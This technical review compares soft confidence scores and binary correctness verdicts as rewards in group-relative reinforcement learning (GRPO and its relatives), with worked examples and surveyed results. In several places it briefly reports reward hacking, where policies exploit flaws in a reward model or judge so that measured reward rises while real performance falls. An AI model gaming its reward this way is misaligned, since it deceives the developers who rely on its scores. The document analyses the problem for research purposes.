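# Soft confidence scores versus binary correctness as rewards in group-relative reinforcement learning

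## Group-relative training and the two kinds of reward

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model answers one prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 and used a year later to train DeepSeek-R1, a model built for multi-step reasoning.

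The grader can be a program, a trained scoring network or another language model acting as judge. Some graders return 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Others return a soft score, such as the probability that the answer is right or the share of a checklist that it meets. A binary score gives a near miss the same 0 as gibberish. A soft score can tell them apart, but it also carries the grader's small errors into training. It is not obvious which kind of score trains the better model, or which is easier for the model to exploit.

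### From reward to update

A language model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each from a probability distribution. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is the policy, π, and its answer y to a prompt x earns a reward r(x, y). Training tries to raise the average reward. The grader may be a compiler or an answer key, so calculus cannot pass through it, but it doesn't have to. The policy gradient, which Xiong, Yao and colleagues set out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), needs only the reward's value:

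gradient = average over sampled answers of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely, and the reward sets how far to move along it. In REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, the trainer samples answers, weights each answer's direction by its reward, averages the results, and takes a small step along that average.

REINFORCE is noisy because, when all rewards are positive, each update tries to make every sampled answer more likely, and the better answers gain on the others only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, a number that does not depend on the answer being scored. As Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues explain in *Back to Basics* (2024), this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, with a good baseline, reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. The reward minus the baseline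 is called the advantage, which is positive for an answer that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models before GRPO, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two objections to the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It also has to be accurate at every token, although the grader usually scores only the finished answer. GRPO drops the value model and uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

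### The GRPO loop

For each prompt, the policy samples a group of G answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16. The grader gives each answer a reward, and the trainer converts the rewards r_1, …, r_G into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Subtracting the mean makes the score relative to the group, and dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a group whose answers all receive the same verdict yields advantages of zero instead of a division-by-zero error. When the grader scores only the finished answer, every token in it receives the same advantage.

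Then comes the update. The trainer often takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers, and with each step the policy moves further from the version that wrote them. GRPO borrows PPO's remedy. For each token it computes ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, and maximises

min(ρ × A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

Multiplying by ρ corrects for the drift, and clipping limits it. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 1 + ε times as likely, and a token with a negative advantage stops at 1 − ε times. Researchers disagree about how much clipping matters. Ahmadian and colleagues, who trained on human preferences with PPO, found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time and that they could remove it without harm. Xiong and colleagues, who trained on maths problems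 with a simpler method that learns only from accepted answers, found that using the ratio without clipping worked worse than leaving the ratio out. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement stage, so a token could become eleven times as likely before it was clipped.

Finally, GRPO can subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Training for R1 used 0.001 and updated the reference model every 400 steps.

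Whether this penalty is needed depends on the grader. A learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to such text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a rule-based checker doesn't have this limitation, so the penalty can be dropped. Many trainers have dropped it, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes β = 0 as standard practice. The argument is slightly overstated, since a policy can also drift into answers that a rule misjudges. But anyone who replaces a checker with a learned scorer and leaves β at zero loses a safeguard that used to accompany learned scorers.

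### RLOO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++

Several close relatives of GRPO change the baseline, the scale or both.

| Method | What it subtracts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group mean | group standard deviation |
| RLOO | mean of the other answers in the group | nothing |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | nothing |
| REINFORCE++ | batch mean | batch standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | group mean, then batch mean | batch standard deviation |

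RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the average reward of the other G − 1 answers as each answer's baseline, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer and the gradient unbiased. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group instead. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the result always equals (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs. The arguments are therefore about whether to divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

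*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is small for a question that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong, so dividing by it gives that question extra weight. The paper calls this a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by answer length, because that division reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers and so encourages them. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition maths with right-or-wrong rewards, Dr. GRPO stopped answers from growing ever longer and made the wrong ones much shorter. The test is weak evidence about the standard deviation, because both divisions were removed at once and the main effect was on length.

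Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, still divide by a standard deviation but compute it over the whole training batch, typically a thousand answers or more. Their basic version needs only one answer per prompt, while the version for reasoning tasks first subtracts the group mean. They object that GRPO computes the numerator and denominator from the same few answers, which biases the estimate, and that when the rewards in a group nearly agree, dividing by a number close to zero inflates trivial differences. The second objection applies mostly to soft scores, since two binary verdicts either match or differ by a full point. In an experiment training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with Python tools, the version that subtracts the group mean averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO.

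Xiong and colleagues found that the normalisation made almost no difference in their maths experiments. They attributed GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE to its ignoring prompts on which every answer fails. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 56.3% over three benchmarks, plain REINFORCE 53.9%, and REINFORCE with all-wrong and all-right prompts filtered out 56.4%. These experiments used binary correctness rewards. Soft scores rarely tie exactly, so few prompts would be filtered out, and dividing by the standard deviation would affect nearly every group. Their result therefore doesn't justify ignoring the standard deviation when rewards are graded.

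### Where the rewards come from

The simplest way to judge correctness is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. For DeepSeek-R1's maths problems, the model put its final answer in a set format, and a program gave it 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice science questions worked the same way with option letters. For code, the program ran the answer against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. Proofs written in a formal language can be checked automatically, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

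A language model can also give the verdict. In one set-up in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model reads code and judges it against a single test case. Such a judge makes mistakes that Lean does not, but a reward of 1 from it counts the same in the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

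Soft scores come from more varied sources. The simplest method is to ask a judge model whether the answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to the token "yes", rather than its yes-or-no verdict. Applying a cut-off to this score gives a binary reward, so the same judge can supply either kind. The score can be read as the probability that the answer is correct only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

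A reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Its training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a reward of 2.3 is not a probability. GRPO suits reward models because subtracting the group mean removes any constant offset in the scores. *DeepSeekMath* makes the related point that GRPO compares answers to the same question, as reward models do in training.

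Other soft scores are fractions, such as the share of checklist items an answer satisfies or the share of tests a program passes. These scores don't have to involve a neural network. For example, DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward for language consistency, the share of words in the target language, to stop the model from mixing Chinese and English. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims against sources, grades the parts of a structured answer separately. An answer with good reasoning but a wrong final label still earns 0.63, while a binary reward would give it 0.

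The remaining family of rewards needs a reference answer but doesn't require the policy's answer to match it exactly. The grader may measure the probability a language model assigns to the reference answer given the policy's reasoning. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) tests a cruder measure, the overlap between the policy's output and a reference output.

In all these cases, the confidence comes from the grader. A policy can also state its confidence in its own answer ("I am 80% sure"), and a separate line of research trains models to do this accurately. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for example, uses a rule-based checker's ordinary correctness verdict as the task reward and the record of successes and failures to teach the model how confident to be. The two kinds of confidence are easy to confuse when a method uses the policy's own network to score a reference answer. In that case,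 the network serves as the grader, and the score is not a statement to the user.

### From learned rewards to rules, and partly back

GRPO was first used with soft scores. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model on answers that a rule had judged right or wrong, then used the reward model's graded scores instead of the rule's verdicts in reinforcement learning. This training raised the language model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

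*DeepSeekMath* presents graded rewards as a strength, because the size of the reward can determine how strongly an answer is reinforced or penalised. Its evidence is that GRPO beat a method that reinforced every correct answer equally and ignored the wrong ones. But GRPO also penalised bad answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the graded rewards. The natural control would have been to run GRPO with the rule's correct-or-incorrect verdicts as rewards. The paper also warns that algorithms of this type rely fully on the reward signal, and that even carefully annotated training data for reward models contains many errors.

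A year later, DeepSeek switched to using only rules as rewards for R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 project. One rule checked the answer and the other checked the format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models for reasoning tasks. Retraining them requires computing power and complicates the pipeline, and they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

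Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a flaw or bias in the grader, so that measured reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or stays flat. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which scores from a helpfulness reward model rose as results on programming contests fell. The case supports DeepSeek's caution, but it involved a preference model on general requests rather than a graded check of mathematical correctness, so it does not show that every soft score fails in the same way.

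DeepSeek still used learned rewards to train the full R1 model. The second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety only for the last 400 because longer exposure risked reward hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, preference rewards became feasible only once rule-based training had made the model's reasoning solid.

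R1's success made rule-based training the default for maths and code, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as a separate stage from preference training, where the reward model is only a noisy proxy for what people want. Graded rewards have since returned to group-relative training, partly because some tasks lack an exact checker. *SoftmaxGRPO* imitates this situation by training on overlap with a reference. Graded rewards are also used where a checker exists. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software agents whose repairs can pass or fail a test suite. It adds a graded signal to rank attempts that received the same verdict, because a group in which every repair fails otherwise provides no learning signal.

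## One group of answers scored both ways

Suppose a policy attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. An exact checker returns two 1s and six 0s. A judge model gives each of the same eight answers a probability of being correct. The correct answers get 0.95 and 0.80. One wrong answer sets the problem up well but makes a mistake in the last line, and it gets 0.40. The other five get 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. With a cut-off at 0.5, the judge would return the same verdicts as the checker.

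The verdicts have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The soft scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.354. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives these advantages:

| Answer | Verdict | Advantage from verdict | Soft score | Advantage from soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 0.95 | +1.84 |
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 0.80 | +1.41 |
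| Wrong, slip in the last line | 0 | −0.58 | 0.40 | +0.28 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0.10 | −0.57 |
| Wrong (three answers) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.05 | −0.71 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.85 |

Standard-deviation normalisation makes the squared advantages in any group of eight add up to eight, unless all the rewards are equal. Switching to soft scores therefore redistributes the advantages without making them larger overall. The correct answer that the judge scored highly gains more than the other correct one, and the clearly wrong answers lose a little more than before. The near miss changes most, because training now makes it more likely even though it is wrong.

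### When a wrong answer beats the average

Under verdicts, GRPO can't reinforce a rejected answer, because its reward is 0 and an average of zeros and ones is never below 0. A wrong answer is reinforced only if the grader mistakenly accepts it. Under soft scores, it only has to beat the group's mean, which may be very low on a hard problem. On an easy problem where all eight answers are correct and the judge scores them between 0.80 and 0.99, GRPO pushes down the ones below the average. Under verdicts, it would leave all eight alone.

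In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat positive advantages for wrong answers as a defect in GRPO's baseline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check other models' solutions. The model reads a question with one right and one wrong solution and rates each at −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward is 1 for preferring the right solution by a wide margin, 0.5 for preferring it narrowly, −1 for a tie or a narrow mistake, and −2 for a confident mistake. In one group with a mean reward of −1.125, a narrow mistake got an advantage of +0.125 before normalisation. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all attempts were failures with positive advantages.

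Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a fixed threshold for correctness:

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

A threshold of 0.5 raises the baseline for the eight answers from 0.30 to 0.50. Before any division, the near miss then gets an advantage of −0.10 instead of +0.10, and the two correct answers get +0.45 and +0.30. Once the group's mean passes the threshold, the method is the same as ordinary GRPO.

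The new baseline scored lower than GRPO on the subject it was trained on and higher on the other. After training on coding problems, it scored 65.5% on coding, averaged over 16 tries per problem, against GRPO's 67.1%. On maths, which neither model had trained on, it scored 61.7% against 60.2%. After training on maths, it scored 61.5% on maths against GRPO's 63.0%, and 47.2% on coding against 47.0%. Leads of 1.5 points on 157 maths items and 0.2 points on 196 coding items are weak evidence for Garg and colleagues' conclusion that their method generalises better.

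Reinforcing the near miss also may not be a mistake. If the judge is calibrated, four in ten of the answers it scores 0.40 are correct, compared with an average of three in ten across the group. Making such answers more likely then raises accuracy on average, even though this particular one is wrong. If a checker can tell that it is wrong, the trainer should use the checker. Otherwise, the trainer has no way to reinforce only the correct answers among those scored 0.40.

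The threshold also doesn't change the training objective on the hardest problems. Where the group mean is always below 0.5, the baseline is constant, and a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The threshold does change the effect of a particular sample. The eight centred advantages now add up to −1.6 instead of zero, so the update mostly takes probability away from the answers the policy just sampled and spreads it over answers it didn't sample. This may well keep the policy's answers more varied, which is part of what Garg and colleagues want.

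Their other complaint, that the group mean is only an estimate from a few answers, is harder to rebut. The group mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time. If this policy's true average score were 0.45 and the eight answers were an unlucky draw, the near miss would get a positive advantage despite scoring below the policy's average. With binary verdicts, an unlucky draw changes the size of an advantage but never its sign.

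### How much each prompt counts

Binary rewards are simple enough to work out in full. Let p be the share of the group that the grader accepts. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared rewards is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The advantages follow at once:

accepted: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

rejected: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

With p = 0.25 these are the +1.73 and −0.58 of the example. A lone success among eight answers gets +2.65, and a lone failure gets −2.65. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, use these two formulas to rewrite GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers. The accepted answers make up a share p of the group, so together they carry a weight of p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)), and the rejected answers carry the same weight with a minus sign. The update on one prompt is therefore

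√(p(1 − p)) × (average direction of accepted answers − average direction of rejected answers)

where an answer's direction is, as before, the change in parameters that makes it more likely. Bay and Yearick prove that this holds exactly for a group of any size.

To see what the division does to the objective, compare this with the gradient of the pass rate itself, now taking p as the policy's true chance of success. Over everything that the policy might write, the directions average to zero, because some answers can become more likely only if others become less so. The gradient of p equals p times the average direction of correct answers. It follows that correct answers have an average direction of ∇p / p and wrong ones −∇p / (1 − p), and the difference between them is ∇p / (p(1 − p)). Putting this into the update gives, for a large group,

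update = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO multiplies the gradient of accuracy on each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate. This weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 2.3 at 25%, and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Dr. GRPO removes this difficulty bias by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives every prompt the same weight.

Small groups reduce the bias, because their answers to very easy or very hard prompts are often all right or all wrong, which gives no update. The chance of such a uniform group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the group size. With eight answers, that is 10% at a pass rate of 25% but 66% at a pass rate of 5%. When uniform groups are included, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets about 1.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time, compared with 2.3 times under the large-group formula. Bay and Yearick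 applied the formula for uniform groups to 215,608 maths problems, each with 64 recorded attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. On a given draw, 44% of the problems would give no update with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64.

Whether the extra weight helps depends on whether the prompts are very hard or very easy. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the hardest quarter to an average pass rate of 99%, compared with 88% without the division. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not help or harm another, as it can in a real network. *SoftmaxGRPO* reports that 36.4% of GRPO's gradient on GSM8K's school word problems went to easy prompts, which the model already solved at least nine times in ten. The paper's own method, which replaces the normalised advantages with a softmax over the rewards, cut this share to 10.0%.

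With soft scores, the weight no longer depends on the pass rate alone. In a large group, the update becomes the gradient of the expected score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which depends partly on how widely the judge spreads them. Suppose the policy solves two problems equally often, but the judge scores answers to one from 0 to 1 and answers to the other only from 0.4 to 0.6. The division enlarges the differences on the second problem until they count as much as those on the first. This helps if the judge could tell good answers from bad but used a narrow range, whereas if it couldn't tell them apart, the division amplifies differences that were only guesses.

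### Changing the scale

If a binary grader gives accepted answers a reward of a and rejected answers a lower reward of b, GRPO produces the same advantages whatever the two values are. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the gap a − b, so rewards of 1 and 0, 10 and −10, or 0.6 and 0.4 are equivalent. A judge that gives every correct answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4 is badly calibrated, but under GRPO it trains the policy exactly as an answer key would.

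As with binary rewards, adding a constant to every soft score or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the update, but any nonlinear transformation does. For example, a probability s and its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), give different updates. Both are natural choices, because a judge model computes raw scores for "yes" and "no", and the difference between them is the log-odds. A score of 0 has no finite log-odds, so the trainer has to set a floor. The table gives the advantages of the same eight answers on several scales, with one column for each soft score.

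| Reward | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 (three answers) | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +1.84 | +1.41 | +0.28 | −0.57 | −0.71 | −0.85 |
| Log-odds, floor 0.01 | +1.85 | +1.19 | +0.44 | −0.31 | −0.62 | −1.31 |
| Log-odds, floor 0.001 | +1.65 | +1.10 | +0.47 | −0.16 | −0.42 | −1.81 |
| Verdict, cut-off 0.5 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Verdict, cut-off 0.3 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

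Log-odds stretch the two ends of the probability scale. The last answer's probability is barely lower than those of the three above it, but on the log-odds scale with a floor of 0.001, its advantage is the largest in magnitude in the group. Much of the update then goes into avoiding one of several bad answers. All these rows use the same judge scores, and the floor determines which answer the policy learns most from.

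A cut-off is the most drastic way to bend the scale. A cut-off of 0.5 discards the judge's uncertainty about the second answer and the partial credit it gave the near miss. A cut-off of 0.3 counts the near miss as correct, although it is wrong, and gives it an advantage of +1.29, more than four times what it gets from its soft score. Soft scores therefore reinforce more wrong answers than a strict verdict does, but they reinforce each one less than a verdict that wrongly accepts it.

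The reward's scale affects the end point of training as well as each step. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength β and no normalisation. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Changing the values of a two-valued reward is equivalent to changing β, but this is not true of rewards with more values. For the two correct answers in the example, with β = 1, using probabilities as rewards makes the ideal policy favour the first over the second by a factor of exp(0.15), or 1.16, relative to the reference model. With log-odds the factor is 4.75. Matrenok and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on a suitable nonlinear transformation of the score has the same optimum as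 training a policy so that the best of its k answers scores highly. The choice of scale is therefore part of the choice of objective, even when it is made for convenience.

### Two answers per prompt

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation is clearest in a group of two answers. If their rewards differ, each lies half the difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the rewards were. As Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, only the sign of the difference remains. The update is the same whether the judge scores the two answers 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.51 and 0.49.

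Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign* that, with binary rewards, the expected normalised update on any one prompt points in the same direction as the gradient of accuracy, whatever the group size. The proof assumes that the answers come from the current policy and that clipping and the KL penalty have no effect. They also show that the result can fail for other rewards, using a counterexample in which a policy chooses with equal probability among three actions that earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

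The average reward is 4/3. The true gradient changes each action's score inside the policy in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average:

⅓ × (0 − 4/3, 1 − 4/3, 3 − 4/3) = (−4, −1, 5)/9

The middle action earns less than the average, so it should become less likely. But suppose training uses groups of two with normalised advantages. The first action earns less than both others, the third earns more than both, and the middle one earns more than the first but less than the third. The expected update is therefore (−2, 0, 2)/9, which leaves the middle action's score unchanged.

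The two directions are only about 11 degrees apart, so training would still improve the average reward. Raising the top reward from 3 to 100 widens the angle to nearly 30 degrees, because the true gradient changes while the normalised one stays the same. The distortion shrinks as groups grow, because the standard deviation settles near a constant for each prompt. *SoftmaxGRPO* proves a related result for its own softmax advantages, which is that the expected update from a finite group is always the gradient of a single objective with binary rewards, but in general is not with three or more reward levels.

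Larger groups don't help in one setting, where policies forecast uncertain events and earn a graded reward for the probability they state. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that normalisation makes these policies overconfident. Suppose that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and that one answer forecasts 70% and another 90%. The reward is minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. The 90% forecast scores 0.08 higher than the other if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't. These differences cancel out when weighted by 80% and 20%, as they should, since both forecasts are ten points off. After normalisation, the size of the difference no longer matters. The 90% forecast scores higher four times in five, so training pushes the policy towards it.

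A larger group doesn't fix this, because all its answers are scored against the same outcome, and the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurs. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, found the same overconfidence in practice, while the accuracy of the agents' top choices hardly changed.

### The noise in a verdict

The strongest argument for soft scores is that they avoid sampling noise. When a trainer samples a "yes" or "no" from a judge model, the judge accepts an answer with a probability of roughly s instead of reporting s itself. The near miss then gets a reward of 1 in 40% of samples and 0 in the rest, so its advantage swings between strongly positive and negative even though the answer hasn't changed.

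The variance of such a verdict splits into two parts:

Var(verdict) = Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)]

Var(s) is the variance of the judge's probabilities across answers, which is useful for training. E[s(1 − s)] is the average variance of the coin flips, which carries no information. If the eight answers are everything the policy might write, the average probability is 0.30 and the variance of the verdict is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The soft scores account for 0.125 of this, and the coin flips for the other 0.085. Using s as the reward removes the coin-flip variance, which is 40% of the total. The near miss alone causes more than a third of the coin-flip variance, because s(1 − s) is largest for the answers the judge is least certain about.

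Averaging several verdicts from the judge has a similar effect. With m verdicts per answer, the variance is 0.125 + 0.085/m, which comes to 0.142 for five verdicts. Reading the judge's probability directly reaches the limit of 0.125 with one call, at least if the judge answers immediately. A judge that reasons first may reach a different probability each time, depending on the reasoning it samples, so a single score still contains some of the noise.

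The same argument applies to the variance of the gradient, which is what matters in training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) shows this for a judge's single sampled verdict. Given the answer, the gradient's variance is s(1 − s) times the squared length of the answer's direction, and averaging the verdicts on a checklist reduces it, provided that the verdicts don't all err together. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, prove a similar result where the randomness comes from the policy. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then samples a final answer. They replace the right-or-wrong score for that answer with the probability that the policy would give the reference answer after the same reasoning. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. The proof assumes that exactly one string counts as correct, so it doesn't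 cover a problem where 8/5 and 1.6 are both right. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also obtains this guarantee by replacing a random reward with its expected value.

The easiest limit of this argument to overlook is that it doesn't apply to a judge with a fixed cut-off. If the judge accepts every answer that scores above 0.5, the same score always gets the same verdict, so switching to soft scores removes no randomness from the verdict. The switch instead changes the goal from raising the share of answers that pass the cut-off to raising the average score.

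Replacing a coin flip with its probability never changes the expected gradient before normalisation, however bad the judge is. But that gradient pushes the policy towards higher scores, which mean higher accuracy only if the scores track correctness. Even a judge that is calibrated on average can fail here. Suppose that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct, but the figure is 90% for short answers and 50% for long ones. The policy can drift towards long answers without losing any reward, and its accuracy falls. This drift also changes the mix of answers, so the judge stops being calibrated. Coin-flip verdicts from the same judge would have the same flaw, with more noise.

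Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the exact equivalence between the two rewards. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the near miss gets +0.10 from its soft score and +0.10 on average from coin-flip verdicts. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the near miss gets +0.28 from the soft score but only +0.18 on average from the verdicts. The main reason is that coin flips widen the spread of a typical group from 0.354 to about 0.45, and GRPO divides by that spread. Removing the noise therefore also makes the informative part of the update larger. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for both rewards is partly comparing step sizes, and the difference in step size may explain some of any gain from soft scores.

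An exact checker has no sampling noise for soft scores to remove, because its probability for every answer is 0 or 1 and s(1 − s) is therefore zero. The verdicts in the example have a variance of 0.1875, all of it from real differences between right and wrong answers. Replacing them with the judge's scores would reduce the variance to 0.125, but only by lowering the scores of right answers and raising those of wrong ones. If soft scores help where an exact checker exists, they must do so for another reason, such as distinguishing one failure from another.

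### When all eight answers fail

When the policy gets all eight answers wrong, binary correctness gives every answer a reward of 0, so there is no update. Suppose the judge instead scores four of the answers 0.02 and the other four 0.03. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. It would give the same advantages to four wrong and four correct answers, even though the judge's scores here differ by only 0.01.

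Hu and colleagues object to dividing by a number close to zero because of cases like this one, which can also occur in groups with more than two score levels. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which lead to the same values after the division as 0, 0.5 and 1. The small constant in the denominator helps only if it is about as large as the spread, which would be a few thousandths for this section's group.

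If the answers with 0.03 really are closer to a solution, the division lets the model learn from a group that would have given it no signal under binary verdicts. But the last hundredth may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as the answer's true quality plus a random error. The variance of the scores is then roughly the variance of the quality plus the variance of the error, and the division makes the total 1 in every group. Most of that variance comes from quality when the answers differ a great deal, but all of it comes from error when they are equally bad, and the update is just as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the gradient that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. For a fixed amount of underlying noise, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples the bound. *Pref-GRPO*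 (2025), a paper on image generation, calls the result an "illusory advantage" and reports that policies exploit it.

These papers all, in some form, avoid dividing a small difference by an equally small spread. Dropping the division helped in the first paper's tests with a learned reward model but made little difference with exact verdicts on maths answers. Subtracting only the mean gives the eight failed answers advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, a hundredth of what four correct and four wrong answers would get under the same rule.

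## A verifier's confidence in place of its yes or no

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, because it takes both rewards from the same verifier. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and college exam questions, with a second language model as the verifier. In some runs the reward was the verifier's yes or no, and in others it was the probability the verifier gave to yes. Using the probability usually produced a better model on the exam questions but made no difference on mathematics.

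They used a model as the verifier because a program can mark too few of these questions. By their count, only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the questions across many subjects have a single-term numerical answer that a rule can check.

### How one verifier gives both rewards

The verifier reads the question, a reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and must reply with one word, yes or no. Its prompt tells it to reply no if the response is unclear or incomplete. It never sees the policy's reasoning, so it only has to decide whether two final answers match. The two rewards are:

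verdict = 1 if the sampled reply is yes, otherwise 0

soft score = P(yes) if the reply is yes, 1 − P(no) if the reply is no, and 0 for any other reply

If yes and no are the only possible replies, the soft score is P(yes) whichever one the verifier gives. If other replies are possible, a no earns more than a yes. Suppose the verifier puts 10% on yes, 70% on no and 20% on other words. A reply of yes then earns 0.10, while a reply of no earns 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the version published at ACL a year later, instead defines the soft score as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), which gives 0.125 for either reply. Its REINFORCE and RLOO results on exam questions match the 2025 results to the last digit, so they almost certainly come from the same runs, and it is unclear which formula those runs used.

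### School maths, and exams without the options

The maths problems come from 773,000 Chinese questions for elementary, middle and high school. Their reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on the level, because many include working or cover several sub-questions. The exam questions come from ExamQA, a set of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and engineering. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer, then had GPT-4o-mini translate everything into English.

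Some questions become very hard to answer in the expected words when the multiple-choice options are removed. One asks what it "belongs to" when students "bomb" each other with compliments, and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times the size of the policy, scores only 22.6% on these exam questions.

Su and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions from each dataset, with four answers per question and a KL penalty of 0.01. The two verifiers were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7B model fine-tuned to predict the 72B model's verdicts. To collect those verdicts, they ran RLOO on 40,000 separate questions with the 72B model as grader and kept all 160,000 graded answers.

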